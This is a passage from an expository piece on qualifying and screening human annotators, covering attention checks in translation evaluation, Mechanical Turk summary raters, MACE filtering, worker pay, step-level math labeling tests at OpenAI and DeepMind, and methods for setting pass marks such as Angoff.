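The average correlation between annotators' scores on the control tasks ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. A correlation of 1 means that two people's scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The Arabic annotators were not necessarily better, because large differences between systems are easy to agree on. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic averaged anywhere from 0.9 to 77 points, partly because some wrote standard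 Arabic instead. The correlation for Chinese was only 0.23, and every system that people evaluated averaged between 70 and 89. Almost all the translations into Maasai were unusable, and the best system averaged 9.8.

Kocmi and colleagues also found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted their agreement, so a project can't use those figures as an easy substitute for a control task.

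### Pearmut and WMT26

*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free tool for running translation evaluations, in which researchers can still test raters with damaged translations. A researcher can require raters to give an item a particular score, mark a particular error, or score a good translation higher than a deliberately bad one. The last check is Graham's comparison without the statistical test.

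The researcher then decides what happens when an annotator gets the item wrong. In a tutorial item, the annotator sees a warning and can't continue until she meets the condition. In an attention check, she sees no warning, and the tool records a pass or failure for the researcher. At the end, the tool can give her an "accept" or "reject" code depending on how many checks she passed. A crowdsourcing platform can use this code to decide whether to pay her. Graham and colleagues had advised against using their test that way.

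A blocking tutorial makes sure that every annotator has given the right answer at least once. But annotators can keep trying, so finishing it shows little about their ability. The tutorial works as training. To use it as a qualification test, a project would have to score first attempts.

Zouhar and Kocmi report that WMT used Pearmut for its main human evaluation in 2026, but they don't say whether WMT turned on the tutorials or the attention checks. WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations of the same text together. This reverses the 2017 design, in which Graham and colleagues showed translations one at a time so that one wouldn't affect the score of another. Showing them together also makes a damaged copy much less useful as a hidden check, because even someone who is barely reading will notice an unrelated sentence beside two normal translations.

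Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this side-by-side format on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT25. The annotators were professional translators who began with an interactive tutorial. The researchers included no damaged translations but kept Graham's other device, the repeated item. Moving from one translation on the screen to three cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. People didn't become more consistent with themselves. When the same person scored a translation twice, the difference was 9.7 points with one translation on the screen and 10.5 with three.

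Zouhar and colleagues argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find mistakes in the others shown with it. Yet their annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen, compared with 1.9 with only one. Without planted errors, no one can tell whether the annotators were making fewer false marks or missing more real errors.

In a smaller comparison with one translation per screen, the new version reduced the average difference between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. The more detailed tutorial may have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because the new version also had clearer guidelines and a scale with labeled steps.

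### Why crude damage can't identify the best annotators

Random words lowered the average score in the 2024 experiment from 79.5 to 52.6. In the side-by-side test with three translations, the two best systems averaged 83.2 and 82.6. An annotator who notices a 27-point problem may still be unable to see the differences between good systems. Averaging over many segments reduces the random variation in annotators' scores, but it doesn't help with a kind of error that most annotators overlook.

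Real errors have also become rare in widely used languages. English-to-Japanese annotators at WMT25 marked an average of one minor error and 0.2 major errors per segment, which typically had about 100 words. Many of the remaining errors are subtle. One system in the 2024 study translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data into a computer. An annotator has to think about which meaning of "enter" the writer intended to catch that error, but she can recognize "squirrels tense" as nonsense without looking at the original.

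Suppose a careful annotator catches 97 per cent of crude damage and an excellent one catches 99 per cent. On ten checks, the careful one gets a perfect score 74 per cent of the time and the excellent one 90 per cent, so the test usually doesn't distinguish them. But if they catch 50 and 80 per cent of subtle errors respectively, their expected scores on ten subtle checks are five and eight.

The MQM experts hired for the 2024 study marked an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's original MQM annotators had marked 3.37 in translations from the same evaluation. Either the new group missed most of the errors or the original group marked many things that weren't errors. This disagreement can't be seen in the new group's result on the random words, of which it marked 76 per cent, more than either of the other groups in the table.

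Better machine translation has weakened another of Graham's controls. Her team expected human translations to score higher than machine translations, and used the difference to help identify cheats. At WMT25, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so an annotator who prefers the machine translation may be right. Poor machine translation causes the opposite problem in a language like Maasai, where a translation that already scores close to zero can't lose much when a program deletes some of its words.

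Damage can also be subtle. To compare Pearmut with an older tool, Zouhar and Kocmi had a language model write three translations of each text with increasing numbers of errors. Annotators using Pearmut gave them average scores of 95, 69 and 33. These translations still differ widely in quality, but a designer could make the differences smaller, down to a single word translated in the wrong sense in an otherwise sound paragraph. Someone who knows both languages well would then have to confirm that the planted error is an error and that the rest of the paragraph has none, which is expert work that Graham and colleagues had avoided.

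## Admitting summary raters on Mechanical Turk

Graham and colleagues could test raters without deciding what score a translation deserved. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) wrote their own gold answers to screen raters of machine-written summaries, and admitted only workers who matched those answers almost perfectly. Of 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers, 12 qualified. These 12 agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did, but it is much less clear that their ratings were correct.

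### The filters and the test

Mechanical Turk kept a record of every worker, which clients could use to restrict who took their tasks. Zhang and colleagues admitted workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Filters like these cost the client nothing, but they don't measure whether someone can judge a summary.

Workers who met the requirements went through a short training. It defined six qualities of a summary, illustrated each with good and bad examples, and showed some fully rated summaries. Workers then had to explain the instructions in their own words. In the test that followed, they read three documents, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary.

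| Quality | "Yes" means that the summary |
|---|---|
| Understandability | makes sense and is worth rating |
| Compactness | doesn't repeat information |
| Grammaticality | has no grammar or spelling mistakes |
| Coherence | is clear, logical and well structured |
| Faithfulness | is accurate and adds nothing to the article |
| Saliency | covers the most important points and leaves out lesser ones |

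The last document also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers. The researchers then sorted the workers into four grades.

| Grade | Result | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Passed the attention check, no mistakes in 18 answers | 8 |
| Silver | Passed the attention check, one mistake | 18 |
| Bronze | Passed the attention check, two or more mistakes | 112 |
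| Block | Failed the attention check | 62 |

Almost a third of the workers failed the attention check, although clients had approved at least 99 per cent of their past work. Clients probably approve a lot of work without looking at it closely. This result suggests that filtering by track record is a poor substitute for testing, though it was the more common method in the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed.

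Only the 26 gold and silver workers went on, so the pass mark was 17 out of 18. This kept out guessers, who would reach it about once in 14,000 attempts, but it also wrongly rejected many workers. A worker who gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time would fail 55 per cent of the time, and one who is right 95 per cent of the time would fail almost a quarter of the time.

Some of the test's questions are also partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a summary covers the most important points. A careful reader who disagreed with the researchers on two such questions got a bronze. A shorter test of questions with definite answers, such as whether the summary adds a fact that isn't in the article, would have been fairer at the same pass mark.

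### An hour of rating as a second stage

Zhang and colleagues then offered the 26 workers an "endurance task", about an hour of paid rating split into ten parts. In each part, the worker read one article and scored four summaries of it from 1 to 10 for saliency. They chose ten parts because they wanted people who could do a lot of work and because workers had to finish at least eight before their agreement was distinguishable from chance.

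Nineteen workers started and 12 finished. Finishing was the only requirement, so this stage selected people who were willing and available, regardless of how good their scores were. One of the 12, a silver worker, usually submitted her scores sooner than the researchers thought anyone could read the article. They assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, which is slow for silent reading, so the timing alone is weak evidence that she rushed. But her scores also agreed poorly with the others', and leaving her out raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. Graham and colleagues had warned that a capable worker could take a qualification test carefully and then rush the paid work, and she may be an example.

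The two stages cost $514, or $42.80 for each of the 12 workers who qualified. That total includes a full endurance payment for all 26, even the seven who never started, so the actual cost was probably lower. The researchers recruited in four rounds of 50 people, which produced one, four, three and four qualified workers. They found no significant difference between the rounds, but were unlikely to find one with such small numbers. A project that needs ten raters by a certain date should allow for a round that produces very few.

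### Agreement on the real task

The actual work involved a different kind of comparison from the qualification test. Each task showed a reference summary and four other summaries of the same news story. Workers gave each of the four two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of its information was also in the reference and one for how much of the reference's information it contained. There were 30 tasks, or 240 scores per worker. All 12 qualified workers accepted, and eight finished within a week.

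Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to 276 workers who had met the entry filters but hadn't taken the test. Twenty of them did each task, and the average worker did about two. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 among the eight qualified workers and 0.08, barely better than chance, among the 276.

The difference can't all be attributed to the test, because the qualified workers had also gone through the training and spent an hour scoring similar summaries. But haste and inexperience don't fully explain the comparison workers' low alpha either. Alpha hardly changed when the researchers kept only the 25 comparison workers who had taken enough time to read and had finished at least three tasks. Grouping workers in fives and using each group's median score raised it only to 0.19.

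The 12 qualified workers agreed with each other more than specialists did. Their alpha on the endurance task was 0.40, compared with 0.20 for three researchers who study text generation. The lower agreement doesn't make the specialists worse judges, since people who have thought hard about what makes a point important may have firmer and more varied opinions about it.

A project can also pay a company to screen workers. Eight workers from CloudResearch, which recruits vetted people on Mechanical Turk, reached an alpha of 0.51 on the same 30 tasks.

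### Filtering the work afterwards

Instead of testing workers first, a client can let everybody work and then discard the unreliable ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model that Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013. It needs no gold answers. The model assumes that each worker sometimes gives the true answer and otherwise picks one out of habit:

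$$P(a_{ij}=k \mid t_i) = \theta_j\,[k=t_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is worker $j$'s answer to question $i$, and $t_i$ is the unknown true answer. The worker's competence, $\theta_j$, is the share of questions on which she deliberately gives the true answer. On the rest, she gives answer $k$ with probability $\xi_{jk}$. The bracket equals 1 if $k$ is the true answer and 0 otherwise. A worker with a competence of 0.6 who otherwise picks among five scores with equal probability is right 68 per cent of the time, because a fifth of her careless answers are correct by luck.

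The computer searches for the true answers and worker competences that best explain all the responses. A worker whose answers often match those of other apparently competent workers gets a high competence estimate, and the client keeps workers whose estimates exceed a chosen threshold.

| Raters kept | Share of workers kept | Tasks with any rater left | Average raters per task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
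| MACE, threshold 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| MACE, threshold 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| MACE, threshold 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Tested beforehand | 4% | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.53 |

The strictest threshold gives the highest alpha but leaves 12 of the 30 tasks with no rater. That alpha is also partly circular, since MACE favors workers who agree with each other, which inflates the agreement measured among those it keeps. The tested workers had no such advantage on these tasks, because the researchers chose them before seeing any of their scores.

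Testing was also cheaper. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of each rater available per task at $27 for the tested group and $175 for MACE at its lowest threshold. The $27 must exclude recruitment, because eight raters at that rate come to $216 and recruitment alone cost $514. Including all of the recruitment cost brings the total to about $91 per rater, still roughly half the cost of MACE, and a client who rehires the same people doesn't pay for recruitment again.

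### Agreeing without being right

To check whether the raters were right, the researchers sampled 50 questions and compared each group's median scores with those of a group of experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the questions. The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the qualified workers, 0.10 for the workers MACE kept, 0.08 for CloudResearch's workers, and 0.83 for the language model GPT-4.

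The 95 per cent interval for the qualified workers runs from −0.61 to 0.65. This is compatible with raters who contradict the experts, ignore the questions, or do a fairly good job, so it does not show that the workers' scores were worthless. GPT-4's interval, from 0.41 to 0.96, at least excludes zero.

These figures also seem to contain a mistake. A correlation of 0.03 over 50 questions should have an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, but the published interval is what 10 questions would give. The scores for all 50 questions, printed in the paper's appendix, give the qualified workers a correlation with the experts of about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55, and GPT-4 a correlation of 0.84. If those scores are correct, the qualified workers' judgments were related to the experts', though weakly. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the MACE group, but 50 questions are too few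 to show that the qualified workers were really better.

Some of the individual answers are clearly wrong. One reference summary was about how rare it is for a chief executive not to speak to the press, and the summary compared with it read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". Raters scored how much of the second text's information was in the first, with 1 meaning almost none and 5 meaning all of it. The experts' median was 1, while the qualified workers and CloudResearch's workers both had a median of 5. At least five of the eight qualified workers must therefore have given the top score.

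Other answers look more like confusion. Two sentences about newborn red pandas differed only in whether the cubs were born "on" or "in" the Isle of Man, yet the qualified workers gave them a median of 2 for shared information. For two nearly identical sentences about a flooded road in Oxford, one with "due to" and the other with "because of", the workers' medians were 2.5 and 5. The experts gave 5 in all three cases.

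The qualified workers may have agreed because they shared a mistake. If most of them scored how similar two summaries were in topic, instead of whether one contained the other's facts, they would have a respectable alpha and still give high marks to a summary with invented details. MACE can't detect a shared mistake because it treats the answer shared by seemingly competent workers as probably correct.

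The experts are also an imperfect standard, since their own alpha was only 0.52. But their disagreement can't explain a low score for two sentences that say the same thing.

The screening was unlikely to catch these mistakes because only the 18 answers in the first test counted toward correctness, and none of them involved comparing two summaries. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a correctness check to the endurance stage, and seeded errors would work well for this. In one of the sampled questions, the machine-written summary repeated the news about the red pandas and added that an elephant calf had escaped a year earlier. Any worker who says that all of its information is in the reference has missed this addition. A designer can add a false detail like that to any reference summary and know the correct answer for certain.

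### What the screening cost the workers

The first test paid $1 and took about half an hour, or about $2 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The 174 people who failed earned nothing more, while the endurance task paid $7.50 an hour. Zhang and colleagues didn't reject anyone's work, so the test didn't lower anyone's approval rate. For a worker who has submitted 1,000 tasks, 11 rejections bring that rate below 99 per cent, which rules out work from clients who use that filter.

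Paying the federal minimum wage for the test would have raised the cost per qualified worker from $43 to about $104, including Amazon's fees. That is a fairer price for the method, though still small for a project that will use the same raters for months.

The entry filters impose a larger burden on workers, which doesn't appear in any project's budget. A new worker has no approved tasks and must build a record on whatever work is open to her. Kummerfeld (2021) found in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* that clients commonly required 5,000 approved tasks or more. He estimated from workers' Reddit posts that reaching 5,000 takes about 2.25 months.

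He calls this full-time work, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week. The total is almost 200 hours, or about five weeks at 40 hours a week. The posts are also few, and the times they report range from a month to a year. At the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 for 200 hours, compared with $1,450 at the federal minimum wage. The 1,000 tasks that Zhang and colleagues required would take around 40 hours at the same pace.

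Workers at companies that label data for AI developers make similar complaints. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union and TechEquity, lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among their grievances. These are allegations rather than court findings. Separately, in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about worker tracking and identity checks at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. The company rejected the allegations, and Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Those complaints concern data protection and don't settle whether companies must pay for assessments.

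Unscreened work also wastes money and effort. The 276 comparison workers completed 600 tasks, and MACE at its most lenient kept about 72 of those tasks, so the client paid for about 528 that it threw away. That is a reason to test workers, but a client can do so without first requiring thousands of approved tasks or underpaying them for the test.

### How much the filters help

Kummerfeld tested whether the entry filters pick out better workers. He divided people into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave them two jobs. The jobs were to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a document and to judge how positive or negative some sentences were. Just over 200 people did each job, usually 14 or 15 per group.

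Approval rate made a clear difference. In the groups below 99 per cent, fewer than a quarter of workers reached the standard Kummerfeld had set for the job of marking mentions. The number of approved tasks had a less consistent effect. Among workers with approval rates of 99 per cent or more, those with more approved tasks did better at marking mentions, but on the sentence job the least and most experienced groups both did better than those in between. Kummerfeld concludes that clients can lower the requirement to 2,500 approved tasks, and sometimes further, without much loss of quality. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the groups were so small that one worker changes a result by about seven percentage points.

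In a follow-up with nearly the same filters as Zhang's team, 60 of 92 workers met the standard for the marking job. The filters let in about one unsuitable worker for every two suitable ones, so clients would still need a test to do most of the screening. Kummerfeld favors opening a short paid task to almost anyone and inviting back those who do well. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, but with demanding entry filters. Dropping the task-count filter would admit more newcomers, but the client would have to pay for more failed tests.

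Projects still combine the two kinds of screening. *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing* (2026) required workers to have more than 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97 per cent, and then to earn a certificate by passing its own tests. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tested workers on 50 videos that experts had labeled, required more than 98 per cent agreement on the categories, and kept seven workers.

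Filters alone are sometimes enough to keep problems rare. *SimulatorArena* (2025) required 1,000 approved tasks, a 98 per cent approval rate and Amazon's "Master" status, paid about $20 an hour, and judged only about 6 per cent of its workers to be low quality. Its workers held conversations with an AI system, though, so a bad submission may have been easier to recognize than a bad rating. The pay may also have helped, but Kummerfeld's experience suggests that pay isn't sufficient, since his sentence job turned out to pay some workers more than $20 an hour and still drew poor work from workers with low approval rates.

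Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close Mechanical Turk on September 30, after 21 years. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that she relied on the platform as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home. Rival platforms use the same kinds of filters. On one of them, Prolific, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) required at least 1,000 previous submissions and a 100 per cent approval rate, so a single rejection would disqualify a worker. Someone who spent months building a record on Mechanical Turk would have to start from zero on Prolific.

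## A 75 per cent pass mark for labelers of mathematical reasoning

The summary raters on Mechanical Turk may have agreed because they shared a mistake, and their qualification test couldn't detect that. Correctness is easier to test in mathematics, because experts can usually agree on the line where an argument goes wrong. In 2023, OpenAI had labelers check a language model's solutions to mathematics problems step by step. Before the main phase of the work, the labelers had to match the researchers' gold answers on at least 75 per cent of 30 questions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the project, whose dataset, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 labels.

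### What OpenAI's labelers did

OpenAI needed the labels to train a reward model, a program that scores another model's output. A label on only the final answer doesn't show where a wrong solution failed, so OpenAI collected a label for every step. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and brought the solution closer. They marked it neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

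In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The model correctly writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, where x is the numerator, and then 5x = 6x − 14. If the next line were x = −14, the labeler would mark it negative and go on to another solution, because in the main phase each task ended at the first negative step. Labelers could see the correct final answer, here 14, but no worked solution, because OpenAI didn't want to bias them toward one method.

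OpenAI mostly gave labelers solutions that its latest reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13 per cent of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, although 74 per cent of the labeled steps were correct. So labelers were usually looking for a real mistake in a solution that seemed convincing.

For the test, researchers did not plant errors but marked the steps in the model's own solutions that a labeler could reasonably call wrong. The main phase then ran in ten rounds. In each round, OpenAI randomly mixed another 10 to 20 problems into the work as hidden checks. It removed labelers whose quality "slipped too far" and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest.

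Lightman and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the 75 per cent over questions or over steps. If they counted steps and the test resembled the main phase, someone who marked every step positive would have matched about 74 per cent of the gold labels, one point short of passing. They do say that they checked whether labelers consistently marked the faulty steps as incorrect, which suggests that they counted questions. In that case a candidate needed to get 23 of the 30 questions right, since 22 is 73 per cent. Counting questions also prevents someone from passing by calling the first step of every solution wrong, because the first step is usually right.

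The paper doesn't report how many candidates failed or how many labelers OpenAI later removed. It offers only indirect evidence that the labels were good. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on the labels picked a correct solution out of 100 attempts 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers. The labels were clearly useful, but OpenAI had no unscreened labelers for comparison, so how much the test contributed is unknown.

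### DeepMind's four-question test

A year earlier, DeepMind had used a much shorter test for a similar job. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators check a model's answers to grade-school problems. They saw a correct solution beside the model's and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that gave wrong information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer.

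The test had four solutions, and candidates had to label at least three correctly. The researchers used only solutions for which three of them had agreed on the first major mistake. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed.

Two people labeled each problem in a fifth of the training set. As a further screen, Uesato and colleagues removed everyone who agreed with the other annotator less than 75 per cent of the time. This eliminated 4 of the 21 annotators and 21 per cent of the training data, leaving 530 of the 675 problems.

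OpenAI's 75 per cent measured agreement with a gold answer, while DeepMind's measured agreement with another annotator, who could also be wrong. Suppose that two annotators each find the right step 90 per cent of the time and never make the same mistake. They will agree on about 81 per cent of the solutions (0.9 × 0.9). If one of them is right only 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 72 per cent, and the better annotator may fall below the threshold because of her partner's mistakes. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk by examining the disagreements, and found that the annotators they removed had typically been the ones in error.

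After the removals, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to remove. When the annotators later judged solutions with correct final answers, they agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. Part of this drop comes from the change of question, because with two possible answers and most of the solutions sound, annotators would agree about 80 per cent of the time by chance. Uesato and colleagues also say that mistakes in these solutions were subtler. One annotator marked a solution wrong because it contained a blank line, and the researchers disagreed.

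DeepMind used only solutions on which three researchers agreed. This ensured that its gold answers were sound, but it left out the borderline cases that annotators would meet later, so the test prepared them poorly for these.

### The chance of passing

A test score is a sample of what a candidate can do. Someone who finds the wrong step 90 per cent of the time might have a bad day on four questions, and someone who finds it half the time might be lucky. If each question is an independent trial, and a candidate has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right, her chance of getting at least $c$ right out of $n$ is

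$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The term $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ questions she gets right. On DeepMind's test, a candidate with a $p$ of 0.9 gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. There are four ways to miss exactly one, each with probability 0.9³ × 0.1, for a total of 0.292. She therefore passes about 95 per cent of the time.

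| Right on average | Passes with 3 of 4 | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 23 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 17% | 4% |
| 70% | 65% | 38% | 28% |
| 80% | 82% | 68% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% | 99% |

All three tests admit most candidates who are right 90 per cent of the time, but they differ in how well they keep out less accurate ones. A candidate who is right 70 per cent of the time, which is below OpenAI's pass mark, has a 28 per cent chance of passing OpenAI's test and a 65 per cent chance of passing DeepMind's. Second attempts would raise her chance of passing OpenAI's test.

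Since only 23 per cent of DeepMind's candidates passed, most of them must have been right much less than 75 per cent of the time. If all 91 had been equally good, each would have been right about 44 per cent of the time. That is still better than guessing, because a five-step solution has six possible answers, including "no mistake".

Real questions vary in difficulty, and a labeler's mistakes on them can share a cause. Suppose a labeler doesn't know that dividing both sides of an equation by x can lose a solution. If 6 of the 30 questions depend on recognizing that error, she will miss all 6, and to pass she can miss only one of the other 24. She might score very well on another 30 questions that don't include the error. The formula is useful for comparing tests, but it makes a person's result look more predictable than it is.

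### Choosing the length and the pass mark together

A test's length and pass mark are better based on the mistakes the project can tolerate, though many projects pick a round percentage and write as many questions as they have time for. The designer chooses one accuracy that is clearly too low and another that is clearly good enough, then limits how often the test may admit a candidate at the lower level or reject one at the higher. The range between them is an "indifference zone", in which the designer doesn't much mind who passes. Wilcox (1976), in *A Note on the Length and Passing Score of a Mastery Test*, described a search that starts from such a zone and finds both the number of questions and the pass mark.

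Suppose a weak candidate is right 70 per cent of the time and a good one 90 per cent, and the project will accept a 10 per cent chance of passing the weak candidate and a 10 per cent chance of failing the good one. The designer can apply the formula to longer and longer tests until one meets both limits.

| Questions | Right answers needed | Weak candidate passes | Good candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
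| 10 | 8 | 38% | 7% |
| 20 | 17 | 11% | 13% |
| 24 | 20 | 11% | 9% |
| 25 | 21 | 9% | 10% |
| 30 | 23 | 28% | 1% |
| 30 | 25 | 8% | 7% |

The shortest test that works has 25 questions and a pass mark of 21, or 84 per cent. OpenAI's test had 30 questions but was much more lenient. If its pass mark had been 25, 8 per cent of the weak candidates would have passed instead of 28 per cent, and 7 per cent of the good ones would have failed instead of 1 per cent.

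OpenAI's choice may still have been reasonable. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organization ETS, Zieky and Perie point out that it is a question of values whether passing someone who should fail is worse than failing someone who should pass. For airline pilots, passing someone who should fail is clearly worse. A project that has trouble finding people with enough mathematics, and that will keep checking them after they pass, can reasonably prefer a low mark.

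Factories face the same calculation when they inspect a sample from a large batch and accept the batch if the sample has few enough defects, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains. (An operating characteristic, or OC, curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true quality.) The sample must be larger when the two levels of quality to be told apart are closer together. In an example from STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a report on military testing, telling 90 per cent quality from 80 per cent with a 10 per cent risk of error each way takes 86 items, of which at most 12 may fail.

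If checking a solution takes five minutes, which is only a guess, an 86-question test would take more than seven hours. Few projects would pay every applicant for that. They can gather much of the same information gradually through hidden checks on annotators who are already working.

But removing people after a single bad round would bring back the problem of short tests. Suppose a labeler who is right 90 per cent of the time sees 15 hidden checks in each of ten rounds, and the company removes anyone who scores below 75 per cent in any round. Her chance of removal is 6 per cent in a given round and 44 per cent over all ten. Combining her results from several rounds would protect her, but the company would take longer to notice a real decline in her accuracy.

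DeepMind could also have tested candidates in stages, asking ten more questions of only the 21 who had passed the first four. This would have required 210 more answers. Asking all 91 candidates would have required 910, about twice as many as the 400 or so labeled solutions DeepMind eventually threw away.

### What a pass says about the candidate

The pass rates above are for candidates of known ability. A project has the opposite problem, since it knows who passed and wants to know who is good. The answer depends on how many good candidates applied. If $g$ is the share of good candidates in the pool, $s$ the chance that a good one passes and $f$ the chance that a weak one does, Bayes' rule gives

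$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g\,s}{g\,s + (1-g)\,f}$$

Suppose 100 people take OpenAI's test, and 20 of them are right 90 per cent of the time while the other 80 are right 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the 20 pass, but so do about 22 of the 80 (28 per cent). More than half of those who pass therefore come from the weaker group, even though the test rejected most of that group.

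| Good candidates in the pool | Good among those passing 8 of 10 | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 47% | 75% |
| 50% | 71% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 91% | 93% | 98% |

A project that recruits from a pool with few suitable people therefore needs a stricter test than one that recruits mathematics graduates. It also can't expect the same results from another project's pass mark, even if it uses identical questions.

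The rule may also explain why four of the 21 candidates who passed DeepMind's test turned out to be unsuitable and were removed. If 16 of the 91 people tested were right 90 per cent of the time and the other 75 only 30 per cent of the time, about 15 of the first group and 6 of the second would have passed, making 21. This mix is invented, and others would fit the same total, but it shows that a test can reject more than nine in ten weak candidates and still admit several.

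### Deriving the pass mark from the questions

A fixed mark of 75 per cent isn't adjusted for how hard the questions are. Someone who misses a quarter of the errors shouldn't be labeling if the errors are obvious, but 75 per cent may be excellent if they are very subtle. Examiners in medicine and education often use the Angoff method instead, which William Angoff suggested in 1971 and credited to Ledyard Tucker.

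The organizers choose judges who know the subject, and together they describe a borderline candidate, someone just good enough to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would answer the question correctly. Adding up a judge's estimates gives the score she expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of the judges' expected scores becomes the pass mark.

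Here is an invented example for people who check mathematical solutions.

| Error in the solution | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Loses a minus sign | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Uses the circumference of a circle for its area | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Finds how many apples were sold, not how many are left | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
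| Divides by x without considering that x may be 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.75 | 3.35 | 4.05 |

The average is 3.72, or 74 per cent. If the designer replaced the last error with another slip in multiplication, the pass mark would rise to about 4.2, or 84 per cent, because a borderline candidate should do better on the easier test.

In theory, a borderline candidate passes about half the time. A test this short can't achieve that, because the pass mark of 3.72 has to be rounded to a whole number. By the judges' average estimates, a borderline candidate would pass 91 per cent of the time with a pass mark of 3 and 62 per cent with a pass mark of 4. Rounding matters much less on a test of 30 questions.

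When judges disagree, Zieky and Perie recommend a discussion where one of the judges with the highest estimates and one with the lowest explain their reasons. Everyone may then revise their estimates, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Zieky and Perie also recommend groups of 10 to 15 judges, which is more than most annotation projects could find.

Even trained judges can set very different pass marks. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers at a medical school in Dubai judged the same 120 exam questions, and their pass marks ranged from 59 to 81 per cent. On a 30-question test, those marks would require 18 and 25 right answers. The teachers' average was 69.1 per cent, and five language models given the same material averaged 68.9 per cent. Either average would have passed 52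 of the 73 students.

The school subtracted one standard error of measurement from these averages before applying them. This is the typical amount by which a student's score varies through luck, and here it was about 4.5 percentage points. The adjustment protects students who deserve to pass but had an unlucky day, but it also passes more students who don't deserve to. On a 30-question test, the same adjustment would lower a 75 per cent pass mark by about eight percentage points, because luck affects scores more on short tests.

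Critics doubt that judges can make the estimates the method requires. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate a minimally acceptable person's chance of answering each item correctly. Earlier research cited in *Insights into the Angoff method* found that discussing the questions brought judges' estimates closer together but no closer to test-takers' actual results.

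Zieky and Perie therefore want a "reality check" of the pass mark against real people's scores. They also describe methods that start from people instead of questions. One of these, the contrasting groups method, suits annotation well. Experts sort people into qualified and unqualified without seeing their test scores, and the organizers look for the score above which most people are qualified. A project could audit some of the ordinary work of 40 annotators from a pilot and compare the results with their test scores. It would then have evidence of whether the test predicts good work, which neither OpenAI nor DeepMind reported.

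### How many hidden checks are enough

Every hidden check takes the place of an item that the project actually needs labeled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for people who estimate numbers, such as prices. They started with a simple model in which worker $j$'s estimate for item $i$ is

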